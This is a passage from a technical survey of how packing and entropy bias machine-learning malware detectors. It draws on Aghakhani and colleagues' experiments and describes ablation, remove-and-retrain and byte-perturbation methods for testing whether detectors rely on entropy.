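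For the "lab" dataset, they packed the same programs again with nine commercial or free packers, including UPX, Themida and MPRESS, and with an encrypting packer of their own. This produced 341,444 files, about 95% of which still behaved like the originals. The experiments described here leave out the 50,723 files from the encrypting packer.

Packing the files in the lab makes it certain which packer produced each one, but the benign and malicious files still differ in other ways. No packer worked on all the programs. tElock succeeded on 89% of the malicious programs and 31% of the benign ones, while MPRESS succeeded on 34% of the malicious programs and 65% of the benign ones. The benign and malicious files from one packer were therefore selected differently from the original programs. All the malware and about three quarters of the benign programs were already packed before they reached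 the lab, so a detector could gain a little from distinguishing programs packed twice from those packed once.

The researchers extracted 56,543 features from each file, including header fields, imported functions, strings, section properties such as entropy, and the size and entropy of the whole file. One of the largest groups consists of 13,000 byte n-grams, each recording whether a particular six-byte sequence occurs anywhere in the file. The researchers used a random forest as the main classifier because it was the most accurate in most of the experiments and easier to interpret than a neural network.

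### Training without packed benign files

The first experiment used 3,956 unpacked benign and 3,956 packed malicious programs from the wild dataset. On new files of the same two kinds, the forest wrongly flagged 2.64% of the benign programs and missed 3.82% of the malware. Aghakhani and colleagues then tested it on the 12,647 packed benign programs, and it flagged 23.40% of them, nearly nine times the rate for unpacked ones.

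That is a serious bias, but the forest had not simply learned that packed means malicious. It still classified more than three quarters of the packed benign programs as benign, even though its training data contained no such programs.

The same kind of training mix had a much stronger effect on the lab files. When the benign training files were all unpacked and the malware was packed with the nine lab packers, the forest flagged 99.76% of packed benign files. The effect was probably stronger because the packed benign test files were packed with the same nine packers as the training malware and carried the same marks. In the wild dataset, benign and malicious programs are often packed with different packers, so many of the benign files lack the marks the forest learned from the malware.

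### Learning to recognise the packer

Two further experiments tested how easily a classifier picks up those marks. In one, Aghakhani and colleagues trained the forest to identify the packer instead of labeling files malicious or benign. They trained it on 107,471 lab files and tested it on another 46,059, and it reached 99.99% precision and recall for each of the nine packers. This suggests that these packers are very easy to tell apart, at least when all of them appear in training.

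In the other experiment, the researchers packed the benign training files with four of the packers and the malicious ones with the other five, so the packer alone was enough to predict the label. They then swapped the two groups of packers for the test. A classifier that relied only on the packer would get every test file wrong, while one that ignored it would do as well as in training.

The researchers repeated this for all 126 ways of dividing the packers, and accuracy ranged from 0.01% to 12.57%. Guessing would have given about 50%. A score this far below chance means that the forest was classifying files by their packers, using the labels those packers had carried in training, even though the contents of the files indicated the opposite label.

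The experiment shows what a model trained this way will learn when the data allow it. Real collections seldom divide packers so cleanly between the classes, so the bias should be weaker in practice. Still, a count of the packers that signature tools recognised in the wild dataset shows that they are split quite unevenly between the classes.

| Packer | Benign files | Malicious files |
|---|---|---|
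| UPX | 1,025 | 2,187 |
| Armadillo | 678 | 676 |
| ASPack | 54 | 202 |
| PECompact | 49 | 307 |
| MPRESS | 3 | 955 |
| dxpack | 0 | 2,293 |
| AHTeam EP Protector | 0 | 271 |
| All recognised packers | 1,866 | 7,582 |

The tools recognised a packer in only about a fifth of the packed programs, and signatures can be wrong, so the counts are a rough guide. UPX and Armadillo together account for 91% of the benign files with a recognised packer and 38% of the malicious ones. Among these files, a rule that flags any packer other than those two would catch 62% of the malware and wrongly flag 9% of the benign files, a balanced accuracy of about 77%. All of these files are packed, so the rule's accuracy comes entirely from differences in which packer was used.

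### Raising the share of packed benign files

If a shortage of packed benign files causes the bias, adding some should reduce it. Aghakhani and colleagues trained a series of random forests, each on 3,077 benign and 3,077 malicious programs from the wild dataset. Across the series, they raised the packed share of the benign files from 0% to 100% in steps of five percentage points. In every test set, half of the benign files were packed. That was the highest share the antivirus company had seen among its customers' benign files, compared with about 75% for malware.

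As the share rose, false alarms on packed benign files fell and the forests missed slightly more malware, but false alarms on unpacked benign files rose from 3.18% to 16.24%. The dataset's lack of unpacked malware helps to explain this increase. Every unpacked training file is benign, so as long as any remain, the absence of packing perfectly predicts that a training file is harmless. At 100%, none remain, and the forest has to classify unpacked files without having trained on any. Part of the low error rate at the start probably also came from a shortcut, which was to treat unpacked files as benign.

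The improvement on packed files is also hard to interpret. Benign and malicious programs in the wild use different packers, so a forest could have learned which packers tend to go with which class. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with lab files, taking equal numbers from each of the nine packers for both classes, and added unpacked benign programs from the wild dataset.

The false positive rate on packed benign files fell from 99.76% to 16.03%. With no unpacked files in training, the forest's overall false positive rate was 12.24% and its false negative rate was 11.16%. Every forest had the same algorithm, available features and number of training files, so the near-total bias at the start must have come from the mix of training files.

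This result also contradicts the common assumption that packing destroys all the information a static detector could use. The packer no longer predicted the label, yet the random forest classified most packed files correctly, so some information about the original programs must have survived. Aghakhani and colleagues add that this information may be unrelated to what the programs do.

### A bias towards packing without the entropy number

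Aghakhani and colleagues listed the 50 most important features for each forest in the two series. The results below show how many of the 50 were byte n-grams, how many were section features, and whether the list included the size and entropy of the whole file.

| Packed share of benign training files | Wild: byte n-grams | Wild: section features | Wild: file size and entropy | Lab: byte n-grams | Lab: section features | Lab: file size and entropy |
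|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 44 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 5 | 0 |
| 20% | 48 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 3 | 2 |
| 40% | 49 | 0 | 0 | 44 | 2 | 2 |
| 60% | 49 | 0 | 0 | 43 | 3 | 2 |
| 80% | 49 | 0 | 0 | 35 | 10 | 2 |
| 100% | 49 | 0 | 0 | 29 | 14 | 2 |

On the wild data, the list never included file entropy or any section feature, such as section entropy. Byte n-grams took nearly every place, even for the forest trained without packed benign files. A detector can therefore be biased towards packing while making little use of any entropy value in its input, and deleting those values might hardly change the detector.

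Surprisingly, neither file size nor file entropy was among the top 50 features in the lab experiment when the bias was strongest, with 99.76% of packed benign files flagged. The five section features in the top 50 might include a section's entropy, however. File size and file entropy both entered the top 50 once the training data included packed benign files. The forest could then no longer rely on the packers' marks and had to separate files from the same packer. Size and entropy can help with that because the benign programs in this collection tend to be larger, and a packed file's size and entropy partly reflect the size of the original. Entropy therefore became important as a clue to the program inside the packing, after it had lost most of its value as a sign of packing.

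The lists are only a rough guide because each split in a random forest considers a random selection of the features, here about 238 out of 56,543, and the forest has only 50 trees. Any one feature is available at the first split of only about one tree in 238, so a useful feature can miss the top 50 by chance. Chance is a less convincing explanation for six absences in a row on the wild data.

The n-grams can also act as a proxy for entropy. Six bytes can take 2⁴⁸ different values, so a megabyte of random data has roughly a 1 in 20,000 chance of containing any of the 13,000 chosen sequences. Well-compressed or encrypted data will contain almost as few. A forest that detects when a file has few of the usual sequences can therefore come very close to detecting high entropy without using the entropy feature.

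The results differed for a support vector machine, another type of classifier. When the training set had no packed benign files, its top 50 features included one of the two whole-file features, on both the wild and the lab data, but they included neither at any higher share of packed benign files. We would expect this pattern if the classifier were using entropy as a sign of packing, but the published counts don't distinguish entropy from size. Whether a detector uses the entropy value seems to depend on the algorithm as well as the data.

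### Packers that were not in the training data

Malware authors often write their own packers, and training on a balanced mix of packers is less useful when the detector is later used on files from a packer outside that mix. Aghakhani and colleagues tested detectors on unseen packers in two ways. First, they trained a random forest on files from the wild, with half the benign ones packed, and tested it on files from each lab packer in turn. Second, they trained random forests on files from eight of the nine lab packers, using 5,235 benign and 5,235 malicious files per packer, and tested them on files from the ninth. The table gives the false positive rates for both tests and for a repeat of the second without byte n-grams.

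| Packer in the test | Trained on wild files | Trained on the other eight packers | Same, without byte n-grams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petite | 74.85% | 5.16% | 12.45% |
| MPRESS | 89.93% | 5.43% | 28.65% |
| Themida | 43.41% | 6.21% | 21.28% |
| PELock | 60.79% | 7.30% | 26.06% |
| UPX | 50.46% | 11.21% | 17.52% |
| Obsidium | 82.10% | 17.42% | 70.09% |
| tElock | 99.28% | 43.65% | 73.98% |
| PECompact | 66.48% | 47.49% | 42.75% |
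| kkrunchy | 100.00% | 83.06% | 55.97% |

The forest trained on wild files missed less than 2% of the malware from any packer, but it flagged between 43% and 100% of the benign files, depending on the packer. Including packed benign files in training was not enough to prevent these false alarms. The forest flagged half of the benign files packed with UPX, even though UPX is the most common recognised packer among the benign programs in the wild dataset.

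The files still contained useful information that this forest had not relied on. Most of the nine packers keep the Rich Header, a record of the tools used to build a program, and a forest trained on that header alone wrongly flagged only 8.44% of the benign files packed with Petite.

Training on eight lab packers worked much better. The false positive rate was below 18% for six of the nine withheld packers, and the forests missed at most 4.53% of the malware from any packer. This looks like evidence that the forests had learned to distinguish malware from benign files despite the packing.

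The researchers then found that the most important features included byte sequences from the headers of CAB files, a Microsoft archive format. In the wild dataset, 39% of the benign programs and 4% of the malicious ones have these sequences among their resources. Most packers leave resource headers readable even when they encrypt the rest, so the forests could use the CAB headers to recognise many packed benign programs. This replaced one shortcut with another, because an archive header has nothing to do with whether a program is harmful.

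It failed where the archive headers were rare. Only 3.5% of the benign files packed with tElock and about 20% of those packed with PECompact had them. For kkrunchy, the missing cue was the version information in a program's resources, which kkrunchy removes and the other packers usually keep. For all three packers, the forests still caught at least 97% of the malware and made nearly all their mistakes on benign files. They seem to have labeled a packed file benign mainly when it contained a cue they had learned to associate with benign files.

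Removing the byte n-grams, which also removed the CAB sequences, raised the false positive rate for seven of the nine packers. The rate fell for PECompact and kkrunchy, which suggests that the n-grams had caused more false positives than they prevented for those two packers.

MalConv did worse than the forests in the same test, with accuracy between 52% and 61% on withheld packers. This is limited evidence about raw-byte models, because the training sets were 20 to 30 times smaller than the one in the original MalConv work.

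The last experiment reversed the direction, training a forest on lab files spread evenly over the packers and testing it on the wild dataset. The forest wrongly flagged 7.27% of the packed benign programs and missed about 42% of the packed malware. Most of its errors were on malware, whereas the forest trained on wild files had made nearly all its errors on benign files. Training evenly across packers had stopped the forest from using packing as a sign of malware, but much of what it learned instead did not apply to the packers that malware authors were using.

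### Newer tests with image-based networks

These findings date from 2020 and are based on programs from 2017. Aghakhani and colleagues also did not study how time affects their detectors. More recent work has applied the same kind of test to image-based neural networks like Cardeira's.

The closest follow-up is *Packing Induced Bias in Deep Learning Malware Classifiers* (Kalapala and Zhang, 2026). In the first of two experiments, they gradually added packed benign programs to the training data of an image-based network. At first the network correctly classified more of the benign files, in line with the earlier results. As they added more, its performance became unstable, which they attribute to traces of packing dominating what the network had learned. In the second experiment, the network did well on packers included in its training data, but its performance dropped sharply on packers it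 had not seen.

A bachelor's thesis from Delft, Rietveldt's *Classifying Packed Malware with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2026), offers some evidence about what makes a new packer difficult. Rietveldt trained one network on unpacked files and another for each of eleven packing treatments, then tested each network on the other kinds of files. The networks sorted files into 14 classes and were scored by F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

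Some treatments encrypted or compressed only the code section and left the rest of the file in place. Networks trained on unpacked files scored about 0.69 on the encrypted versions and 0.68 on the compressed ones. They scored at most 0.15 on files from UPX, MPRESS and Mangle, which alter the layout of the whole file. Networks trained on files packed with UPX's default setting scored about 0.85 on files packed with its "brute" setting, which searches harder for good compression, and vice versa. They scored about 0.35 on files that UPX packed with a different compression method, LZMA.

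Compressing the code sections raises their entropy, but the networks kept much of their accuracy as long as the file's layout stayed the same. They lost nearly all of it when a packer both compressed the code and rearranged the file. Changing the layout therefore seems to reduce these networks' accuracy more than raising the entropy does.

This evidence is limited, partly because Rietveldt used synthetic programs, with the same number of unpacked files and the same 14 classes as in Cardeira's thesis, where every unpacked file had a near-duplicate. The scores may be higher than they would be on real malware and, like Cardeira's, they do not measure detection directly. Image-based networks may also be unusually sensitive to packing. According to Rietveldt, *Assessing the impact of packing on static machine learning-based malware detection* (Gibert, Totosis and colleagues, 2025) found that these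 networks performed worst on packed files among the static detectors compared.

Alkhateeb, Ghorbani and Lashkari (2025), in *Packed Malware Detection Using Grayscale Binary-to-Image Representations*, trained networks of the same general type to separate packed from unpacked files and report that the networks also recognised packing by tools that were not in the training data. Packing leaves visible traces that carry over from one packer to the next, while the traces of malice that detectors find in packed files mostly do not. A detector can therefore easily learn to use packing as a shortcut if packing correlates with malice in its training data.

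### Equal packing rates with different packers

The obvious remedy is to collect data in which benign and malicious files are packed equally often. In the real-world datasets that researchers use for training, however, malware is packed far more often than benign software, according to *Beyond the Wrapper* (2026). In *ViPER*, Qaiser, Tahir and colleagues (2026) assembled a nearly balanced collection of 100,000 benign and 100,000 malicious Windows programs, and counted 73.08% of the benign files and 76.20% of the malicious ones as packed.

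A rule that flagged every packed file in this collection as malware would have a balanced accuracy of 51.6%, barely better than guessing. Qaiser and colleagues conclude that packing alone cannot separate malware from benign files, which is true when packing is recorded only as yes or no.

However, even when both classes are packed at equal rates, they may use different packers. Qaiser and colleagues write that packed malware tends to look like uniform noise, which they associate with encryption and custom compression, while packed benign files such as installers and archives show more structure. A network could learn that difference without learning anything about what the programs do.

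They counted a file as packed if Detect It Easy reported a packer, a protector or an installer. A benign installer and a piece of malware inside a custom encrypting packer therefore both count as packed, though the two files have little in common. This labelling makes it more likely that the 73% and 76% describe largely different kinds of file.

Malicious and benign programs can be packed at similar rates even when some of the packers differ. Aghakhani and colleagues cite a study by Rahbarinia, Balduzzi and Perdisci of 3 million programs downloaded from the web in 2014. In that study, 58% of the malicious files and 54% of the benign ones used known packers. More than half of the 69 packers appeared in both classes, but some, including NSPack and Molebox, appeared only in malware.

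Qaiser and colleagues trained one network to detect both malware and packing from the same images, so the two tasks can be compared directly. Its balanced accuracy was 96.88% for packing and 85.21% for malware. This gap may exaggerate how much easier packing is to detect, because the packing labels came from a tool that looks for fixed patterns in the file. Still, the high packing accuracy is consistent with the near-perfect packer identification in the 2020 experiments.

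A better control is to match the two classes packer by packer, as the 2020 lab series did. For files collected in the wild, this requires knowing which packer produced each file, and the tools that identify packers make mistakes. *Semantic Validation of Packer Identification Tools* (2026) measured the effect of these mistakes on 14 malware classification methods by correcting them and then unpacking the files. Results improved across the classifiers, but by very different amounts. Experimenters can avoid the identification problem by packing the files themselves, but packers fail on some programs, so the choice of packer affects which programs are in the experiment. They can at least restrict both classes to programs that every packer in the study handled successfully, so that changing the packer does not also change the set of programs.

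## Removing entropy features from the detector

In feature ablation, an experimenter removes or neutralises the entropy features, leaving the collection of files unchanged, and measures how much worse the detector performs. This is simple for a detector that works on extracted features, because it only requires editing a few columns of numbers. The results are easy to misread, partly because "removing a feature" can mean several procedures that test different things, and partly because other columns often contain the same information as the entropy column.

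### Four ways to remove a feature

Let S be the features to remove and R the rest, so that each file has the values (x_S, x_R). Let f be the trained detector and A its accuracy on the test files. Any other measure of performance could replace accuracy.

| Procedure | Formula | New training? | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace by a constant c | A[f(x_S, x_R)] − A[f(c, x_R)] | No | What does this detector lose when S is the same for every file? |
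| Shuffle across files | A[f(x_S, x_R)] − mean A[f(x′_S, x_R)], with x′_S taken from a random file | No | What does this detector lose when S comes from the wrong file? |
| Drop and retrain | A(f trained on S and R) − A(f trained on R) | Yes | What does S add for a model that has everything else? |
| Train on S alone | A(f trained on S) − A(guessing) | Yes | What can a model learn from S and nothing else? |

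The results of the first procedure depend on which constant replaces the entropy value. An entropy of 0 bits describes a file that repeats a single byte value, and a detector's response to such a file is little help in predicting its ordinary behaviour. Experimenters therefore often use the average entropy of the training data.

Shuffling keeps individual values realistic but assigns them to the wrong files. A shuffled vector might pair an entropy of 7.9 bits with a byte histogram that consists mostly of zeros, a combination no real file could have. Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026), in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, prove that if groups of features depend on each other, taking one group from one file and the rest from another produces inputs that are not distributed like real files. Their proof concerns SHAP, a popular attribution method,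 but shuffling mixes files in the same way. Some of the measured loss may therefore come from the detector's behaviour on impossible inputs.

Both procedures test the trained detector itself, so they come close to measuring its reliance on entropy. But that reliance doesn't always change accuracy. If shuffling entropy turns 50 correct verdicts into errors and 50 errors into correct verdicts, accuracy stays the same even though the detector uses entropy. Counting the changed verdicts as well would catch such cases.

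Dropping a feature and retraining tests what the algorithm can learn from the remaining data. The new model may use other features in place of one the old model relied on heavily. Performance can even improve. In *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Windows Malware Classification* (2023), Dambra, Han and colleagues trained random forests on features from the file itself, on about 90,000 features recorded while the program ran, and on both together. Leaving the runtime features out of the combined set raised the F1 score from 0.948 to 0.957.

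The entropy-only baselines are trained on S alone. Like dropping and retraining, this method produces a new model each time, so the results vary slightly with the random choices made in training. To account for this, Aghakhani and colleagues repeated each experiment on five random splits of the data and averaged the results.

### Two features that carry the same information

Suppose, for illustration, that a collection has 1,000 malicious and 1,000 benign files and that a detector receives three yes-or-no features:

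- High entropy occurs in 900 malicious files and 100 benign ones.
- A compressed-section flag agrees with high entropy in all but 20 files. Ten malicious files have high entropy without the flag, and ten benign files have the flag without high entropy.
- A suspicious import occurs in 600 malicious files and 400 benign ones, independently of the other two features within each class.

Entropy alone classifies 90% of the files correctly, the flag alone 89% and the import alone 60%. All three together still give 90%, because the import is too weak to outweigh the others. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each detector loses when entropy, the flag or both are removed. The last two rows are for detectors that use only one of the features.

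| Test | Entropy | Flag | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop and retrain | 1 | 0 | 30 |
| Shuffle, for a detector that uses only entropy | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Shuffle, for a detector that uses only the flag | 0 | 39 | 39 |

Dropping either feature alone barely lowers performance, because the other replaces it. Dropping both leaves only the import and lowers performance by 30 points. So even if removing entropy makes little difference, the detector may still use entropy, and entropy may still be informative. Retraining also cannot distinguish the two detectors in the lower rows, even though one relies entirely on entropy and the other never uses it.

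Grouped ablation removes entropy together with every feature that carries much of the same information. Some of these features are clear from their definitions, such as the byte histogram, which is enough to compute whole-file entropy. Correlations in the data can suggest others. A more direct check is to train a model to predict entropy from the remaining features. If its predictions are accurate, the removal was incomplete.

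Removing entropy and its related features as a group also removes other information those features contain. Removing the byte histogram, for example, removes the frequency of every byte value. Dropping entropy alone tends to understate its contribution, and dropping the whole group tends to overstate it, so experimenters should report the performance loss from each.

Some features, by contrast, are informative only in combination. Removing either feature of such a pair loses their whole joint contribution, so adding the losses from the two separate removals counts it twice. Mohseni and colleagues found this pattern in EMBER2024 among the data directories, headers, digital signatures and imports. Removing such features together gives the correct total but does not show how to divide it between them.

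### Entropy in the EMBER features

EMBER's entropy-related features are easy to group, but there are many of them. *Accuracy and Efficiency Trade-Offs in LLM-Based Malware Detection and Explanation* (2025) reports that the 2018 version has 2,381 features, including 256 in the byte-entropy histogram, 256 in the byte histogram and 255 in the section group, which includes the entropy of individual sections. Together these three groups make up almost a third of the features. The newer *EMBER2024* features also include whole-file entropy in a general group, along with the file's size and first four bytes. Deleting only the byte-entropy group would therefore leave plenty of entropy information behind.

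Mohseni and colleagues measured the average correlation between EMBER2018's feature groups and found that the byte histogram, byte-entropy histogram and string features correlate more strongly with one another than with the section and header features.

Several recent experiments train on some of these groups or remove others. *Enhancing Malware Detection Using Machine Learning Models* (2026) describes the model with the narrowest set of features, trained only on EMBER2024's 256 byte-histogram features, about a tenth of the full vector. Even this model does not isolate entropy, because byte frequencies also show how common zeros, printable characters and particular instruction bytes are.

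*EMBER2024* also covers Linux programs, Android packages and PDF documents. The software cannot extract Windows headers or imports from these files, so their detectors had only general file features, strings, the byte histogram and the byte-entropy histogram. They still did well, with AUCs of 0.9933 for Linux, 0.9868 for Android and 0.9912 for PDF. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious file scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The two histograms provide 512 of the 696 features, but the string features include searches for 76 suspicious patterns. The scores don't show how much each group of features contributed, and they may not carry over to Windows.

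The software-analysis company GrammaTech (2026) ran an ablation on about 500,000 programs from EMBER2018, grouping the features by the tool that produced them. One tool parses the file, another disassembles its code, and a third applies rules that recognise capabilities such as network access. With features from all three tools, the detector scored 0.994. The parsing tool supplies headers, imports, sections, histograms and strings together, so removing its output cannot isolate the effect of entropy.

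None of these experiments removes the byte-entropy histogram on its own. Doing so would probably reduce performance only slightly because other features overlap with it, so a small drop would not rule out reliance on entropy. A more useful test would remove both histograms, the section entropies and the whole-file entropy together, and keep the rest of the section group.

An ablation should report detection at a fixed false positive rate as well as AUC, because when AUCs are this close to 1, a loss in detection may barely change them. The main *EMBER2024* detector has an AUC of 0.9949, yet it misses 5.5% of malware at a threshold that flags 1% of benign files.

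Studies report feature-importance scores much more often than ablations, and the scores can easily be mistaken for ablation results. Fauzan, Pinandita and Utomo (2026), in *Large-Scale Static Malware Detection Using Classical Machine Learning Models*, conclude that entropy-based features played an important part in their EMBER detectors. Dambra and colleagues, using different features and files, found that whole-file size and entropy together received only 0.35 of 100 points of importance, while byte n-grams received 51.38. These totals are weak evidence against entropy because they cover two features in the first group and 13,000 in the second. The average n-gram received far less than either size or entropy would if those two shared their points equally. Neither team removed the entropy features and measured the loss in performance.

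### Programs encrypted from end to end

Aghakhani and colleagues removed file entropy from the features in an experiment designed to leave a static detector almost no other useful information. They wrote a packer called AES-Encrypter, which encrypts an entire program with AES under a random key and attaches the result as an overlay to a small program that decrypts and starts the original. The small program is always the same, so its headers, imports and instructions cannot help a detector. Well-encrypted data look random, so the overlay's content should not help either.

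The researchers trained a random forest on 11,929 benign and 11,929 malicious files packed this way, then tested it on 5,113 of each.

| Features available to the forest | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All features | 72.67% |
| All except file size and file entropy | 56.85% |
| The same, after selecting the n-grams and strings again on balanced data | 50% |

The forest was right nearly three times in four, when it should have done no better than chance. The main reason is that encryption hides a program's content but not its length. AES works on blocks of 16 bytes, so the encrypted version is almost exactly as long as the original. Benign programs in this collection tend to be larger than malicious ones, so length still helps distinguish them after encryption.

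The overlay's size also affects the entropy of the whole file, because a longer overlay dilutes the small program more than an equally random shorter one. Suppose the small program takes up 40 kilobytes, half of them zeros and half evenly mixed byte values. With a random overlay of 60 kilobytes, the zeros make up 20% of the file, and the whole-file entropy is about 7.10 bits. With an overlay of 360 kilobytes, the zeros make up 5%, and the entropy rises to about 7.87 bits.

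In these files, entropy is almost a function of size, like the two overlapping features in the invented example. Aghakhani and colleagues removed size and entropy only together, so the loss of 15.82 points is the effect of removing both. If they had removed only entropy, the forest could have used size instead and would probably have lost very little. Larger files also had higher entropy and were more often benign, so high entropy was evidence that a file was harmless, which is the reverse of the usual shortcut.

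The remaining accuracy of 56.85% is too far above 50% to be chance in a test of 10,226 files. Aghakhani and colleagues attribute it to how they chose the n-gram and string features. Their original collection contained more malware than benign software, so the procedure favoured sequences common in malware. When they repeated the selection on a balanced set of encrypted files, accuracy fell to 50%.

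Short strings may have caused most of this effect, because the six-byte n-grams almost never occur by chance in encrypted data. A given four-character string appears about once in every 4,000 megabytes of random data, but the researchers had 16,900 string features, some of them only four characters long. Longer overlays would match more of these strings, which would give the forest another indirect measure of size. Whatever the cause, anyone who removes features and retrains should also repeat the feature selection, since the old list may still reflect the removed features.

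The experiment shows that a forest will use size and entropy when it has almost no other evidence. Most packers leave more of the original program visible, so a detector trained on their output may use entropy much less.

### One family of features at a time

Commercial and free packers leave more information visible, as Aghakhani and colleagues found when they trained a separate forest for each of their nine lab packers. In each experiment, the same packer had processed both the benign and the malicious files, so the forest could not infer the label by recognising the packer. With all features, accuracy ranged from about 92% for kkrunchy to 97% for Petite. The researchers then trained forests on one family of features at a time.

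| Family used alone | Accuracy | Packers for which it was little or no help |
|---|---|---|
| PE headers | Above 90% for every packer | None |
| PE sections | 91.23% to 96.72% | None |
| Opcode n-grams (short instruction sequences) | 65.75% to 89.01% for six packers | Obsidium, tElock, Themida |
| Imported functions | 89.11% for UPX | tElock, Themida, kkrunchy |
| Rich Header | 89.03% for Themida | Those that often strip it, such as Obsidium and MPRESS |

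Section features alone did about as well as all 56,543 features together. The section features include the entropy of each section and the mean, minimum and maximum entropy across sections, but also sizes, addresses and permissions, so the result can't be attributed to entropy alone.

Header features alone gave more than 90% for every packer, and no forest with all features exceeded 97%. Retraining without any section features should therefore lower the score by less than about seven points, unless the remaining non-header features reduce it. Such a small loss might lead an experimenter to conclude that section entropy hardly matters, even though a forest with access to it could be using it heavily.

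Whether high entropy suggests malware also depends on the packer. MPRESS places the start of the program in its second section, and that section's entropy was one of the most important features for the MPRESS forest. It averaged 6.16 bits in benign files and 5.77 in malicious ones, so higher entropy suggested a benign file. With Obsidium, the corresponding section's entropy is always close to 8 bits, and the feature didn't help there or with Themida or PELock.

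The same thing happened with the size of the initialized data, which was the most important header feature for every packer except UPX. Malicious files had larger values than benign ones for five of the packers and smaller values for three. For UPX, the two distributions were very similar.

A detector trained on files from several packers could recognise the packer from other features, then use entropy differently for each one. Its average response to higher entropy could then be close to zero, even though entropy changed many individual verdicts. Shuffling entropy across all the files would also mix the packers' typical values, so the drop in performance would partly reflect the detector's difficulty in recognising the packer. An experimenter who knows which packer produced each file can shuffle entropy only among files from the same packer, which measures what entropy adds once the packer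 is known.

### Testing the smaller model on unfamiliar files

The accuracy losses so far were measured on test files that resemble the training files. Removing a shortcut feature should lower accuracy on such files but leave it unchanged or raise it on unfamiliar ones. Comparing the full and reduced models on each kind of file separately can reveal this pattern, which is not visible in a single accuracy figure.

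Two of the experiments on unseen packers remove features from the detector. In one, removing the byte n-grams reduced false alarms for only two of the nine withheld packers. For kkrunchy, one of the two, missed malware also fell, from 2.50% to 0.38%, so the n-grams had worsened both error rates. For Themida, both error rates rose, with missed malware increasing from 3.29% to 10.37%. For five other packers, false alarms rose while missed malware fell. The effect of removing a feature can depend on both the packer and the kind of error.

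The other experiment trained forests on programs from the wild using only the Rich Header. False alarms fell sharply for all five packers that always preserve this header, for example from 99.28% to 32.38% for tElock, while the forests still missed less than 2% of the malware. This drop would be expected if the full forest had relied on shortcuts, but the experiment removed almost all the other features at once, so it doesn't show whether entropy was one of those shortcuts.

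*EMBER2024* includes 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product on VirusTotal detected at first. An experimenter could use them to compare how detectors with and without the entropy group handle unfamiliar malware. Because these files are all malicious, the experimenter would also need benign files from elsewhere, including packed ones, to test for the false alarms that an entropy shortcut should cause.

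### Remove-and-retrain and its critics

Sara Hooker and colleagues developed dropping and retraining into a standard test in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), under the name remove-and-retrain, or ROAR. They wanted to compare attribution methods for image classifiers. For each method, the procedure has four steps:

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image by their attributed importance.
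2. Replace the top fraction, such as 10% or 50%, with an uninformative average value.
3. Train a new network on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

A good ranking puts the most useful pixels first, so removing pixels in that order lowers accuracy faster than removing them at random. Several popular attribution methods did no better than random removal.

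The network is retrained because the altered images look unlike any it was originally trained on. Without retraining, a fall in accuracy could come from lost information or from the unfamiliar input. Retraining showed that Cardeira's blackout test was misleading for this reason. Giles Hooker, Lucas Mentch and Siyu Zhou make a related criticism of shuffling in a 2021 paper, *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation*. They argue that a sound measure of a feature's importance requires training at least one more model.

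One objection to remove-and-retrain is that it tests a new model rather than the one under investigation. In the invented example, retraining produced the same result for a detector that used only entropy and one that never used it. Duplicate features can also keep accuracy high after removing features the original model relied on. An experimenter could then wrongly blame the attribution method for ranking those features highly.

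Yao Rong and colleagues raised a subtler objection in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022). Because the procedure removes different pixels from each image, the pattern of missing pixels can reveal the label. A retrained network can learn from that pattern, and its accuracy then no longer measures the information in the remaining pixels.

The same leak could easily occur with malware. Suppose an experimenter zeroes out every window whose entropy is above 7 bits, then retrains a detector on the altered files. Packed files now contain long runs of zeros in place of the packed data, and the new detector can learn that such runs are a sign of malware. So the position and extent of the high-entropy bytes are still visible. Deleting the same columns from every feature vector avoids this problem, because the gaps are identical for all files.

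### Detectors that take raw bytes

MalConv, MalwareFormer and other raw-byte detectors have no entropy column to delete. Cutting high-entropy regions out of the files instead of zeroing them would avoid long runs of zeros, but it would shorten packed files and shift the bytes after each cut. It would also remove any strings, resources or code fragments in those regions. If the retrained detector then did worse, the cause could be the missing entropy, the missing content or the changed layout.

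Restricting the training data to files with similar entropy would prevent a new detector from learning much from whole-file entropy, but it could still learn from entropy differences between regions of a file. The restriction also changes which programs the detector learns from, and it does not test the original detector. To test whether an existing raw-byte detector relies on entropy, an experimenter has to change the bytes in its input and account for everything else that this changes.

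## Changing a file's bytes while holding entropy fixed, and the reverse

In a controlled perturbation, the experimenter changes one property of a file and compares the detector's scores for the original and the altered copy, leaving the detector unchanged. Changing bytes seldom alters only one property, so the experimenter needs several kinds of change with different side effects.

### Measuring the change in score

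Let s(x) be the detector's score for file x, and let T be the change. The paired difference is

d(x) = s(T(x)) − s(x)

and the experimenter averages it separately over benign and malicious files. A probability of 0.999 has almost no room to rise, so it helps to convert probabilities to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), before subtracting.

Averaging the score changes separately for benign and malicious files can help distinguish two causes. If a detector uses high entropy as a sign of malware, raising entropy should raise the scores of both classes. If the change only destroys useful evidence, benign files should score higher and malicious files lower, because the detector can no longer tell them apart.

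Pairing also makes the test much more sensitive. Suppose log-odds vary between files with a standard deviation of 3, while the differences d(x) have a standard deviation of 0.5. With 400 files, the standard error of the average difference is 0.025. Comparing 400 unaltered files with 400 different altered ones would give a standard error of about 0.21. The experimenter should also report the spread of the differences and the share of changed verdicts, because opposite changes can cancel in the average.

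The altered files don't need to run, because a static detector never executes its input. A detector that parses the file does need intact headers and a valid section table, so experimenters usually change only the contents of sections or the overlay.

### What each change preserves

The cleanest way to change a file's bytes while holding entropy fixed is to relabel the byte values. The experimenter picks a one-to-one mapping π from the 256 byte values to themselves and replaces every byte b with π(b). This removes the file's strings, instructions and familiar byte sequences but leaves the entropy of every window unchanged. If the value 65 occurred 12 times in a window, π(65) now occurs 12 times there, so the entropy formula adds up the same terms in a different order.

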